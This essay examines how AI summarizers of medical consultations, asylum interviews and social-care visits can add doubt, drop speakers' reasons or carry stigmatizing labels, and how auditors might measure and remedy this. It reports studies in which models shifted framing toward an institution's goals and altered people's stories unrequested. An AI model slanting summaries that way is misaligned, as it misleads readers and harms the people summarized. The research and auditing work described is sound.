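For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable the speaker is and I is how much credibility the speaker receives. Taken literally, the formula gives the same result whether a listener believes someone too little or too much, so an auditor also has to record the direction. A transcript also seldom shows how reliable a speaker is, which is a harder problem. An auditor can instead look at how much doubt people expressed in the conversation and check that the summary doesn't add more. However, a summary that repeats a doctor's unfair doubt would pass this test.

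They also borrow measures of inequality from economics, which can reveal differences that group averages hide. Suppose one summarizer keeps 70 percent of every speaker's main points, while another keeps 90 percent for half the speakers in each group and 50 percent for the other half. Both treat the groups equally on average, but the Gini index, which is 0 when everybody gets the same amount, is 0 for the first and 0.14 for the second. A summarizer that kept only 10 percent of everyone's points would also score 0, so the index is useful only alongside the size of the deficit. Quaresmini and colleagues tried their indices on a simulated recommendation platform, and they acknowledge that such proxies do not capture the whole wrong.

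### What each method compares

Once auditors have a definition, they can choose among methods that differ in what they compare or hold constant.

| Method | What it compares or holds constant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | The summary's words and the source's | What the remaining words imply |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | The estimated meaning of the two texts | The direction of a change |
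| Factual-consistency check | Each summary sentence and the source | Omissions, order and tone |
| Lexicon | The same word list for every text | Context, and wording not on the list |
| Trained classifier | The same labeled examples for every text | Whatever the labelers overlooked |
| Sentiment score | Positive or negative tone | Whom or what the tone concerns |
| Counterfactual swap | One account under two identities | Slant that affects everybody, and ways of speaking |
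| AI judge | The same instructions for every summary | Blind spots it shares with the summarizer |
| Expert reader | The summary and a professional's understanding of the source | What the speaker meant |
| Speaker's verdict | The summary and what the speaker meant | How other readers will take it |

ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, while BERTScore matches words by their embeddings, so *pain* can match *ache*. Researchers designed both to compare a summary with a reference summary. Subbiah and colleagues instead compared each summary with its interview, measuring how much of the summary had a match there.

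This kind of score gives the higher score to the wrong summary of the remark about the tablets. In *Patient insists pain is "still a ten" and claims to have taken the tablets*, six of the 14 words (43 percent) also appear in the remark. In *Pain remains 10/10 despite taking the tablets as directed*, only two of the nine words do (22 percent), *the* and *tablets*. The first summary casts doubt on the patient, yet it scores higher, mostly because it puts the patient's own words in scare quotes.

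Embeddings would help with *remains* and *still*, but a similarity score measures only how close a summary is to its source, so two summaries that favor opposite sides can score the same. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarize 200 Swiss court rulings for different legal roles. In private-law cases, OpenAI's o1 wrote one summary for a lawyer on the plaintiff's side and another for a lawyer on the opposing side. Average embedding similarity to the ruling was 0.748 for the plaintiff's side and 0.750 for the opposing side, and word overlap was 0.228 and 0.227.

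### True facts in a different light

A factual-consistency check tests whether the source supports each sentence of the summary. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, AI models debate each sentence from assigned positions. Even a good debate cannot reveal a point the summary leaves out, because the summary has no sentence about it.

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how much a summary can favor one side when the source facts stay the same. They wrote 160 scenarios about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favor and three against. Twelve models or model settings summarized each set of six facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The researchers compared which facts appeared,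 how much space they got, which came first, whether the numbers were kept and how favorable the wording was.

The models rarely dropped facts. GPT-5.4 kept the same balance of favorable and unfavorable facts on average, but its framing score rose by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to one statement in five moving from neutral to favorable wording. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" counts as a shift toward favorable wording. The score rose by 0.30 for DeepSeek v4 with reasoning turned on.

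Another AI model scored the framing. That model was given the institution's goal, which may have made it more likely to detect favorable wording, but it had the same information about both versions, so this should not explain the whole difference. The design is useful because it varies who commissions the summary. A hospital could have its scribe summarize the same consultations for the next doctor and for its legal department, then compare the results.

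Counting favorable facts can also give a different result from asking readers. In the Swiss study, summaries for a defense lawyer scored as less favorable to the defendant on one automatic count than summaries for no particular reader. Yet legally trained annotators, who read only five criminal cases, judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense. They were probably responding to the arguments and wording, which a count of facts leaves out.

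A better check would also compare reasons. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes mapping the arguments for and against each proposal in a debate, then comparing that map with one made from the summary. Applied to a clinical note, this approach might detect if "She has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated" were shortened to "She has not been taking iron."

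### Automatic detectors of slant

Lexicons are easy to apply and inspect, but they find only the words someone thought to include. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* used nine terms, including *combative*, *hysterical* and *unmotivated*. None of the nine expresses doubt about what a patient said, so a note full of *claims* and *insists* could go unflagged. A longer list can produce false positives, as the one in Zhou and colleagues' study of AI scribes did by counting *control*.

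A trained classifier can use context to judge whether a word is stigmatizing. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, compared how well a keyword search and a language model they had trained on labeled intensive-care notes could find stigmatizing language about addiction. On difficult notes, where a listed word might be harmless (a "junky" cough, for instance), the keyword search had an F1 score of 0.34 and the trained model 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

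The trained model did much worse when stigmatizing notes were rare. On notes from another health system, it scored 0.98 when half the notes were stigmatizing and 0.76 at the real rate of 0.72 percent. Much of the drop comes from false positives among the many neutral notes. At that rate, if a detector correctly classifies 98 percent of both stigmatizing and neutral notes, only about a quarter of the notes it flags will be stigmatizing. An institution that tests a detector on a balanced sample will therefore overestimate how often the detector's flags are correct.

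The labels can be wrong too. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 of the trained model's apparent false alarms and judged that ten were stigma the original labels had missed. When the researchers asked the model to explain those 93 decisions, it reversed 45 of them.

Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, show how much a detector's results depend on its settings. They had two small Llama models classify 3,643 hospital notes without training them for the task. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and whether the prompt included six labeled examples. The table shows six of the 12 combinations.

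| Model size | Temperature | Examples | Stigmatizing notes caught | Neutral notes wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | Yes | 94.1% | 52.6% | 70.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.75 | Yes | 90.8% | 52.2% | 68.9% |
| 8 billion | 0.25 | No | 15.2% | 1.7% | 57.6% |
| 3 billion | 0.75 | Yes | 38.2% | 9.0% | 65.1% |
| 3 billion | 0.25 | Yes | 28.9% | 5.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 0.25 | No | 2.0% | 0.3% | 51.9% |

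Examples and model size mattered more than temperature. The most accurate setting flagged more than half of the neutral notes as stigmatizing, and the least accurate caught almost none of the stigmatizing ones. A program that labeled every note neutral would have been right 51.1 percent of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but two hospitals using the same model could still report very different amounts of stigma because their prompts differed by a line.

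A more basic problem with sentiment scores is that different tools may measure different things. Rickman tried three tools on the care records and their summaries. One scored the male and female versions of the same source text differently, so Rickman excluded it. The other two tools' scores correlated at only 0.09. As summaries got longer, one of these tools rated them more positive and the other more negative.

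Both tools did rate Gemma's summaries as more positive about women. But Gemma was also leaving out women's illnesses, and a text that mentions fewer illnesses tends to sound more positive, so a developer might mistake the omission for an improvement. Rickman first tested the tools on swapped source texts, a precaution that would be just as useful for classifiers and AI judges.

### AI judges and expert readers

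An AI judge scores summaries according to written instructions. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with seven clinicians on a form covering nine qualities of a medical summary, including whether it is stigmatizing. The ratings from OpenAI's o3-mini came close to the clinicians', with an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1. The model took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while clinicians took about ten minutes.

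This is encouraging about summary quality in general, but it gives little information about stigma. Clinicians scored stigma yes or no and the other eight qualities from one to five, so the researchers left stigma out when they compared the qualities individually. A judge could reach high overall agreement while missing most stigmatizing wording. Panels of AI judges did not help either. The best panel scored 0.77, and in one example discussion led its members to give organization five out of five when the clinicians' median was three.

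A judge can also guess the speaker's opinion from the summary alone. Auditors need to test such a judge on mild opinions as well as forceful ones, because most of the models in the *Stance Drift* experiment by Liu and colleagues did best with "agree strongly".

Expert readers can notice problems that the instructions don't mention, such as a summary of one of the life stories leaving out a brother's death. But they often disagree. The psychology researchers who rated those summaries gave the same rating 58 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed 74 percent of the time on whether a rating belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale. In the Swiss study, kappa for whether a summary favored one side was 0.47 in criminal cases and 0.28 in private-law cases.

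The coders of the gender-expansive records reached an agreement of 0.85 after several rounds of aligning their judgments. Such training makes a result easier to repeat, but it may also teach readers to ignore reactions that the definition doesn't cover, so it makes sense to collect their free comments before training them.

### The speaker's own verdict

None of the expert readers had lived through what the interviewees described. Qualitative researchers sometimes show interviewees a transcript, summary or interpretation of their interview and ask whether it reflects what they meant, a practice called member checking. If an interviewee never thought of his treatment as "rejection", he is best placed to object to that word.

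*From Context to Care*, a commentary on stigma detection, calls for involving patients and communities because they may use language differently from clinicians, but it does not test how well this works. In the public deliberation study, people rated summaries of their own opinions. A model trained to predict those ratings was only moderately accurate, which is a good reason to keep asking people themselves.

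A patient who receives a finished summary from a hospital may feel some of the pressure to agree that Laura, the emergency patient, apparently felt, and asking "Is this correct?" encourages them to say yes. Auditors could first ask the patient what the next doctor most needs to know, then show the summary and ask what is missing or what the patient would put differently.

Speakers can object to a statement that is true, and they may not know that doctors read *denies* as routine wording. Some will be too ill or upset to take part, and those who distrust the institution may be the least likely to reply. Speakers' judgment of a summary is the best evidence of what they meant, but it does not show for certain what happened or how a clinician will read the note.

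### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its AI scribe adds doubt to patients' accounts. It collects 200 summaries for each of two groups of patients, A and B. Two readers compare every summary with its transcript, without knowing the patient's group. They flag a summary if it contains at least one doubt marker, such as *claims*, that has no basis in the conversation. Lee and colleagues similarly scored admission notes by whether they contained at least one term, and used the number of terms as a further check.

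The readers flag 18 summaries in group A and 8 in group B, or 9 percent and 4 percent. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.0245, or 2.45 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 9.8 points.

This is some evidence that the scribe adds doubt more often to group A's summaries, but the gap could be trivial or large. If the readers changed their minds about one of the 18, the interval would include zero, running from about −0.2 to 9.2. The calculation also assumes that the 400 summaries are independent. If a few doctors supplied most of them, the true uncertainty would be greater.

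The result does not show that the scribe reacted to anyone's identity. Group A's consultations may have been longer or covered more disputed events, which would give the scribe more occasions to write *claims*. The result also does not show that any reader believed these patients less. The eight flagged summaries in group B are also failures.

An automatic detector might have hidden the gap. If a detector makes errors at the same rates for both groups, the gap it finds is

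(share of flawed summaries caught + share of clean summaries passed − 1) × the true gap.

With the error rates of Xavier and colleagues' most accurate setting, that is (0.941 + 0.474 − 1) × 5, or about 2.1 points. The detector would flag around 113 summaries in group A and 109 in group B, a difference that chance could easily produce. With their least accurate setting, it would flag about one summary in each group. A detector with different error rates for the two groups could even show a gap where none exists.

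A paired design would control for differences between consultations. The hospital could take 200 transcripts and have the scribe summarize each twice, changing only the patient's stated identity. Suppose the totals are again 18 and 8, and six transcripts are flagged under both identities. That leaves 12 flagged only as A and two only as B. The difference is still 5 points, but the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 8.6 because the comparison no longer includes variation between patients. If no transcript were flagged under both identities, pairing would hardly narrow the interval, but it would still rule out different conversations as the cause. Running each transcript again under the same identity would show how often a marker appears or disappears by chance.

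Neither design would detect what the scribe left out. A summary that omitted the failed tablets, or the reason somebody stopped taking iron, would count as clean, as would the letter that attributed the word *impulsively* to Laura. The count also misses the opposite error, in which a doctor gives a good reason for doubt and the summary omits it. To find these errors, readers have to list each speaker's main points and reasons from the transcript before seeing the summary, then check which ones it includes and in whose words.

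### Combining the tests

No published audit seems to combine all these methods, but a sensible order would put the cheap, narrow tests before the slow, open-ended ones:

1. Auditors, clinicians and some of the people whose words the system will summarize write down the harms they want to detect, with an example of a better summary for each.
2. Readers check a sample in both directions, looking for unsupported statements in the summaries and for missing points and reasons from the transcripts.
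3. The auditors run identity swaps and repeat runs on the same transcripts. They also change the stated purpose of the summary, to see whether it leans toward the institution.
4. A lexicon or classifier searches a much larger set. People check some of the summaries it passed as well as those it flagged, separately for each group, and the auditors publish the error rates and settings.
5. Expert readers who don't know the speaker's group or the system's settings say what impression each summary gives them of the person, before they see the transcript.
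6. Speakers say what they most wanted the reader to know, then read their own summaries and mark what is missing or wrong. The auditors offer help to people who need it and report how many did not reply.

If speakers keep raising a problem that the earlier tests couldn't count, the auditors need to add it to the definition and test again.

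## What should a summarizer be built to do with someone's words?

A hospital can learn from an audit that its AI scribe leaves out patients' reasons, but it still has to decide which reasons to keep and for whose benefit. If nobody decides, the model's defaults determine which reasons are kept.

### One note, four purposes

Chen (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, lists four aims of a clinical note: reminding clinicians of their own reasoning, informing other professionals, serving as a legal and billing record, and educating the patient. The aims are in roughly historical order. The legal aim arose with malpractice liability, and the educational one has grown as more patients read their notes online.

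Here is how each aim might shape the note about the patient whose tablets "don't touch" the pain. The wording and extra details are invented.

| Aim | A line that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Reminder to the clinician | Could this be nerve pain? If the next drug fails too, rethink the diagnosis. |
| Communication with colleagues | Pain 10/10 after two weeks at full dose. No relief. Switching to a different type of drug. |
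| Legal and billing record | Patient reports taking the tablets as I advised, without relief. Discussed alternatives and side effects. |
| Patient education | The first tablets haven't helped your pain, so we are trying a different kind. |

The word *reports* is useful in the third line because a lawyer may need to know that the doctor did not watch the patient take the tablets. It would be absurd in the fourth line, where the patient would be reading about their own report. The first line is useful to the doctor but might frighten the patient.

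A language model could easily write all four versions from one recording, but somebody would have to check each one, and they might contradict each other. Chen instead uses the four aims to train clinicians, and wants them to explain their reasoning in language that both colleagues and patients can follow. Chen also worries that doctors who stop writing notes will do less of the thinking that writing requires. In that case, the first line would remind the doctor of reasoning that the software supplied.

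In Chen's list of four aims, the patient is a reader to educate. None of the aims is to record what the patient wanted others to know, although Chen does want notes to preserve patients' dignity.

### The speaker's emphasis or the reader's task?

Suppose a social worker visits a widower to assess whether he needs help at home. The widower talks mostly about no longer being able to get to his wife's grave. He mentions in passing that he has stopped cooking and has fallen twice in the bath.

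The official who decides on funding needs to know about the cooking and the falls. If a summary gave each subject as much space as the man did, he might not get the help, and he may not know which of his remarks count towards the decision. But the grave is what he cares about. A care plan based only on the official categories might send someone to make his lunch when he would rather have a lift to the cemetery. The categories also reflect the council's idea of need, and they are unlikely to change if the record leaves out everything outside them.

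The reader's task seems the better default for deciding a summary's length and order, because a summary the official can't use usually won't help the widower much either. But this assumes that the two want roughly the same thing. If the reader is an insurer looking for grounds to refuse a claim, a summary designed around that task could work against the claimant.

A modest compromise is to reserve one line in every template for what the speaker most wanted the reader to know. An official can read "Most upset that he can't visit his wife's grave" in seconds. The designer would need to make the line compulsory, since a model with a word limit would otherwise probably drop it first.

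### Stigmatizing words already in the record

A man comes to a hospital with back pain, and a model summarizes ten years of his records for the doctor. One note from 2021 calls him "drug-seeking" and gives no reason. The model could treat the phrase in several ways.

| Choice | Line in the summary | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Drug-seeking patient with chronic back pain. | The new doctor adopts an old verdict without knowing whose it was. |
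| Attribute it | A 2021 emergency note calls him "drug-seeking" without giving a reason. | The label still reaches the new doctor. |
| Neutralize it | Chronic back pain. Asked for opioids in 2021. | The summary hides the verdict and may invent a request. |

The best argument for neutralizing harsh wording is that such wording makes both clinicians and models choose less treatment. It may also make software less accurate. In Doximity's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, the palliative care physician Lindsey Ulin mentions a study of 60,000 intensive-care admissions, in which a model predicted deaths less accurately if its training notes contained stigmatizing language.

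But the label may explain why the man has gone without adequate treatment since 2021. He would need it if he made a complaint, and the hospital would need it to find out whether its doctors treat some patients unfairly. A summary that leaves it out could make a biased record look fair. The neutral line in the table could also be wrong, because the 2021 doctor might have written "drug-seeking" when the man only named a drug that had worked before and didn't ask for it.

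Attributing the label "drug-seeking" to whoever wrote it is probably best when the label affected the patient's care or came with evidence. If the note recorded that he had twice run out of oxycodone early, a careful prescriber would want to know, and the summary could report that without the label. An unexplained "drug-seeking" gives the new doctor nothing to act on, so the summarizer could leave it out, tell the reader that it has omitted a judgment, and link to the original note, which would stay intact. People would need to test this approach before relying on it, because models can be influenced by stigmatizing language they fail to detect.

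The developer of a scribe faces the same choice when a doctor says something harsh aloud during or after a visit, but can also have the scribe show the doctor both the original phrase and a plainer one. The doctor can then choose between them, so their words aren't changed without their knowledge.

### When to quote

Quotation marks are most useful around words that a paraphrase would weaken or replace. When Laura, the emergency patient, answered "To kill myself," quoting her would have recorded her intention better than any summary. "They don't touch it" is also worth quoting, since a clinician might otherwise write "inadequate relief". A pain score should not go in quotation marks, because doctors routinely write "10/10" without them, and marks around "still a ten" would suggest that the writer has some reservation about it.

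One test of a quotation is whether the writer would also use quotation marks if a colleague had said the same thing, and another is whether it is long enough to make the speaker's point. A single quoted word often sounds sarcastic, while a whole clause usually sounds like a person talking. Quoting the clinician too would make the marks look less like a sign of doubt, and could restore details such as who told the patient to take the tablets.

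There is a good case for quoting less. A vivid phrase can embarrass someone for years, and a quotation that reproduces an accent or a grammatical mistake invites readers to judge the speaker's class or education. Ulin sensibly advises doctors to "quote patients thoughtfully", but leaves them the difficult task of deciding what counts as thoughtful.

Readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's exact words, but software can get those words wrong. A developer can have a simple program reject any quotation that does not match the transcript. That would catch invented quotations but not speech-recognition errors. If an interpreter was present, the transcript may contain only the interpreter's words, so the summary would need to make that clear.

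### Harsh words about oneself

A woman with diabetes tells her doctor, "I'm just lazy. Half the time I skip the insulin." A summary could describe her as lazy, note that she calls herself lazy, or mention only the skipped doses.

The case for keeping the word "lazy" in the summary is that the patient chose it. Removing it imposes the view that she should think better of herself, and may hide a sign of shame or depression. A doctor who reads "describes herself as lazy" might ask what makes it hard to take her insulin and learn that she can't afford it.

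The case for leaving out a patient's remark that she is lazy is that people say things about themselves that they would not want in a file. She may have been joking, or criticizing herself before the doctor could. In the record, her remark could look like the doctor's opinion, and later summaries could drop "describes herself as" and keep "lazy".

The summary has to mention the missed doses in either case. "Blames herself for missing doses" seems a reasonable default, because it keeps the self-criticism without endorsing it. Her exact words matter more if the conversation is about her mood, since a psychiatrist may need to know how she talks about herself. The doctor could also ask whether she wants the self-criticism written down.

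### Real inconsistencies

People also contradict themselves. Suppose an asylum applicant says early in an interview that the police came to his house in March, and later that they came after the harvest. The official deciding his claim has to judge whether he is telling the truth, so a summary that left out the contradiction would mislead the official. It could also hurt the applicant, who may have an explanation but would not know to give it.

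Including the discrepancy in the summary is also risky. The two remarks might be 30 pages apart in the transcript, and placing them side by side makes them look more important. He may have been talking about two visits, or a harvest that falls in March, or the interpreter may have made a mistake.

A fair entry could read: "Dates the police visit to March (page 6) and to after the harvest (page 36). The interviewer did not ask about the difference." This gives the official both statements and shows that the applicant has not had a chance to explain. It also avoids *but* and *claims*, which would add a judgment. If the interviewer did ask, the same entry should include the applicant's answer, because a summary that includes the contradiction without the explanation is worse than one that omits both.

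Not every difference deserves an entry. If one answer is "about three weeks" and another is "most of a month", listing them as a contradiction would create a problem that wasn't in the conversation. A designer could limit entries to points relevant to the decision, but someone would then have to define those points.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule about transforming text, for example by translating or reformatting it. The model "should not change any aspects of the text" that nobody asked it to change. In a chat, it may point out that other changes seem warranted. If another program will use the output directly, the model should make the requested change without comment.

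In the example, a developer asks a model to label the types of data in some buggy code and return only the result, so the model adds the labels and leaves the bug alone. By the same logic, a model translating an angry complaint should leave it angry. The rule is much less helpful for summaries, because anyone who asks for a summary has asked the model to change nearly everything. The rule is also an aim that models don't always meet. In van Nuenen's experiment, they altered people's stories in ways nobody had requested, even when the prompt asked them to preserve the author's voice.

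OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions count matters more for the speaker. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product and then the user. Quoted text and the output of other software have no authority. In a typical AI scribe, the vendor is the developer and the clinician is the user, while the patient's words reach the model as a transcript. If the patient says, "Please write down that the tablets didn't work," the model receives the request as information and doesn't have to follow it.

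Without this rule, anyone could take control of a model by hiding commands in a web page or an email. But it also means that the model has to follow the speaker's wishes about their own words only if the vendor or the clinician tells it to. OpenAI does tell the model to consider what third parties would plausibly want when it interprets an instruction, but that gives them less influence than letting them give instructions themselves.

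OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Summarizing the words of a patient who calls herself lazy is probably one of those situations. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

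Some of the new material in OpenAI's Model Spec would suit summaries well. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, models should now distinguish between what a user said and what the model inferred. They should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. They should also consider the audience, so if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in an email it drafts to her colleagues.

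OpenAI wrote these rules about the user, but a developer could extend them to anyone whose words a model summarizes. The letter saying that Laura "told us" she had acted impulsively did not separate what she said from what the practitioner inferred. The diabetic patient's "lazy" was a remark made once, to one listener. Mowshowitz also quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which fairly describes a summary that replaces what a person said with what the summarizer assumes they meant.

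One of the five values in the new version could have the opposite effect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "care" as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Attending to a patient's circumstances might mean including the reason she missed her insulin in the summary. But writing *denies* and *complains of* is also a professional norm.

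Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to deceive people through technically true statements or selective framing. That nearly describes the summary in which the patient *insists* that his pain is "still a ten". But the rule concerns false impressions that Claude creates intentionally, and a model may write *insists* only because clinicians often do.

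Neither company's document guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. When OpenAI measured compliance with the text-only parts of an earlier version of the rules, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That overall score combines many kinds of request, so a hospital can't learn from it how often a model changes a patient's meaning.

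### Who checks the summary?

Official guidance on AI scribes generally relies on professionals to catch mistakes. In its 2025 guidance, for example, NHS England expects clinicians to review a scribe's output. Evaluations of two other public services show how much this depends on who does the checking and how long they have.

The British Home Office has tested a tool that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents the tool as an aid for the officials who decide claims. The stakes are unusually high because an applicant's own account may be most of the evidence.

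Technical specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it. They removed 9 percent for being inaccurate or missing information, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in them. The government had not yet put the tool into operational use at the time of that answer. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than officials without them, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

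The time saved presumably excludes the specialists' work. If the Home Office used the tool without them, roughly one in 11 of the summaries reaching officials would be faulty. Officials could catch the faults only by reading the transcripts carefully, which would use up some of the 23 minutes. Officials' confidence is also a poor measure of quality, since a fluent summary that leaves out an applicant's explanation may inspire more confidence than a messy one that includes it.

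The specialists judged accuracy, and the officials judged whether the summaries were useful and trustworthy. The published figures do not show whether applicants would have recognized their own accounts in the summaries. Applicants are not told when officials use the tools on their cases, according to *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, a discussion notice from the university SOAS, so they could not easily object.

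Many applicants also speak through an interpreter or in a second language. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that this adds to the risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. That is plausible given how readily medical scribes repeated interpreters' mistakes, although a human summarizer working from the same English transcript would repeat many of them too. The group's later paper, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), calls for an independent investigation, guidance for caseworkers and remedies for the applicants affected.

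Social care has moved faster: 85 British local authorities use AI transcription tools, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by the Christian charity CARE (2026). The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland during 2025, according to the social care advice organization CASCAIDr (2026).

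Many of the social workers liked the tools, which saved time on paperwork, and some said this improved their relationships with the people they supported, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). A social worker who isn't typing can presumably listen better, which might do more to preserve a speaker's perspective than any change to the summary's wording.

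But some of the errors were serious, such as the official records CARE mentions that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. A person described that way might receive an urgent visit, or lose an argument about whether they can look after their children, without knowing where the idea came from. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Imogen Parker (2026) warns that the consequences could be serious if nobody reviews the output properly.

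It is not always clear who should review an AI summary. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that social workers' views on accuracy and on responsibility for oversight varied widely. Information for Practice describes them as fully accountable for the output despite a lack of training and guidance. Making them accountable for errors does little to help them find those errors.

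Councils' own evaluations put efficiency ahead of outcomes for the people receiving care, according to Eichler. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's description of current approaches as "limited and light-touch". The institute interviewed staff, so its interviews are better evidence about mistakes that social workers noticed than about mistakes that only the person described would recognize. The interviews also don't show how common the mistakes are.

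### Reading and correcting your own record

Patients can find out what a summary says about them more easily than asylum applicants can. Blease, Salmi and colleagues (2021), in *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, describe "open notes", which let patients read their clinicians' notes online. Sweden began in one region in 2012 and had included every region by the end of 2018. By 2021, more than 4.5 million of its roughly 10 million people had looked at their notes. In the United States, a federal rule has required health organizations to offer electronic access on request since April 2021, unless this would create a substantial risk of harm.

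Many clinicians opposed this. Doctors in the first Swedish region reported the project to nine different authorities to try to stop it. They and their American colleagues often predicted that patients would be confused or anxious and would take up more of their time. Blease and colleagues call this testimonial injustice, because it rests on a stereotype of patients as emotional and unable to understand.

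The charge seems fair for some of the comments they quote, such as a nurse's claim that patients who read their notes "still have no clue what is going on". It is less convincing when applied to everyone who worried about workload, because a doctor can wrongly predict more phone calls without thinking badly of the callers.

A British doctor quoted in the paper raised another objection, fearing that clinicians would stop recording useful but upsetting observations, such as a mismatch between a patient's symptoms and the examination, or concerns about how well someone is looking after themselves. If so, open notes would make the record more neutral even before any software processed it. Some patients, such as those with a controlling partner, could also be in danger if someone else read their notes. Blease and colleagues agree that withholding access can be right in such cases.

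Reading a note is a useful safeguard only if the patient can change it. Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which the United Kingdom has kept in its own law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement. In the United States, privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, let patients request an amendment. The provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then submit a statement of disagreement.

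These rights work best against plain errors. A patient who gave a pain score of ten could ask to correct a note that lists seven. A patient whose note reads *insists* would have a harder time, because they did make the statement and the law does not require a sympathetic verb. The right to complete a record may be more useful here, since the patient could add that the tablets gave no relief. Two of the four summaries at the start left that out or made it unclear.

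Laura's case would be difficult even with these rights. She could object that she never told anyone she had acted impulsively, but the hospital could point out that she once said "Yeah." She would need the recording to show how little that meant. Deleting recordings soon after the summary is written protects people's privacy but removes the best evidence for a correction. One answer might be to keep each recording until the person has had a reasonable chance to read the summary.

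The larger weakness of these rights is their timing. With open notes, patients usually see a record after the clinician has written it, and a right to correction comes later still. By then, another doctor may have read the note, or an official may have decided a claim. None of these rights gives people a general opportunity to see a summary before anyone relies on it. A person who doesn't know that software wrote a summary of their interview may not think to ask for it.

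Chen raises a related problem for doctors. If patients now check their notes and doctors don't usually review what the AI wrote, the patient may be the first person to read the note carefully.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies are practical with current technology, and each handles a different failure.

| Remedy | What it does best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Prevents wording that somebody anticipated | Wording and omissions nobody listed |
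| Links to source passages | Lets a reader check what the summary contains | Anything the summary omits |
| Retained quotations | Keeps the speaker's own concepts and force | A biased choice of quotations |
| Review by the speaker | Finds missing points and unwanted words | People who can't or don't reply |

The easiest way to change how a summarizer treats someone's words is to change its instructions. Ulin reports that 35 percent of 14 models' answers to 60 clinical questions contained stigmatizing language, and that giving the models a list of terms to avoid cut this to 6 percent. That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, and a hospital would have little reason not to try it. But a model told to avoid *noncompliant* may write "did not follow advice", which also leaves out the patient's reason. The models were also answering questions, so they had no existing account to preserve.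 In a summary, a ban on *lazy* could remove a patient's own description of herself.

Instructions can require content as well as forbid words. "Give the person's reason whenever you report that they missed a treatment" would have kept the patient's constipation in the note about her iron tablets. So would "use the person's own term for an experience, and put any clinical term beside it". Such instructions are easy to test by counting how many of the reasons in a transcript appear in the summary.

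Links let a reader click on a sentence in the summary and see the passage it came from. In the letter about Laura, a link from "impulsively" would have shown the reader the practitioner's question and Laura's one-word reply. But busy readers often won't click on links, and an omitted remark has no sentence in the summary to link from. A developer could also highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary did not use, so that a clinician could check them for anything important in less time than it takes to read the whole conversation.

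Quotations kept in a summary reach readers who never click through to the original. One or two sentences that express the speaker's main point or main disagreement would let a later doctor compare the speaker's own words with the professional's version. The choice of sentences can still be slanted. A model that always picked the angriest one would make a reasonable person look hostile, so it makes sense to let the speaker choose when possible.

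Of the four, only speaker review can show what the speaker thinks is missing. It is also the most expensive, and it doesn't work for everyone. A confused or frightened person may approve anything, and a parent under investigation has a reason to object to accurate statements. Speakers should therefore be able to add comments but not delete what the professional observed. If the speaker and the professional disagree, the summary can include both versions and name who gave each one.

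How much review is worthwhile depends on what the reader will do with the summary. For a routine prescription, a patient could read the draft on a screen before leaving the room. For an asylum claim, an official could have the summary read back to the applicant through an interpreter before deciding. The applicant whose police visit had two dates could then explain that the harvest was in March. Even if reading it back took ten minutes, it would use less than half of the 23 minutes the tool saved in the Home Office's pilot.

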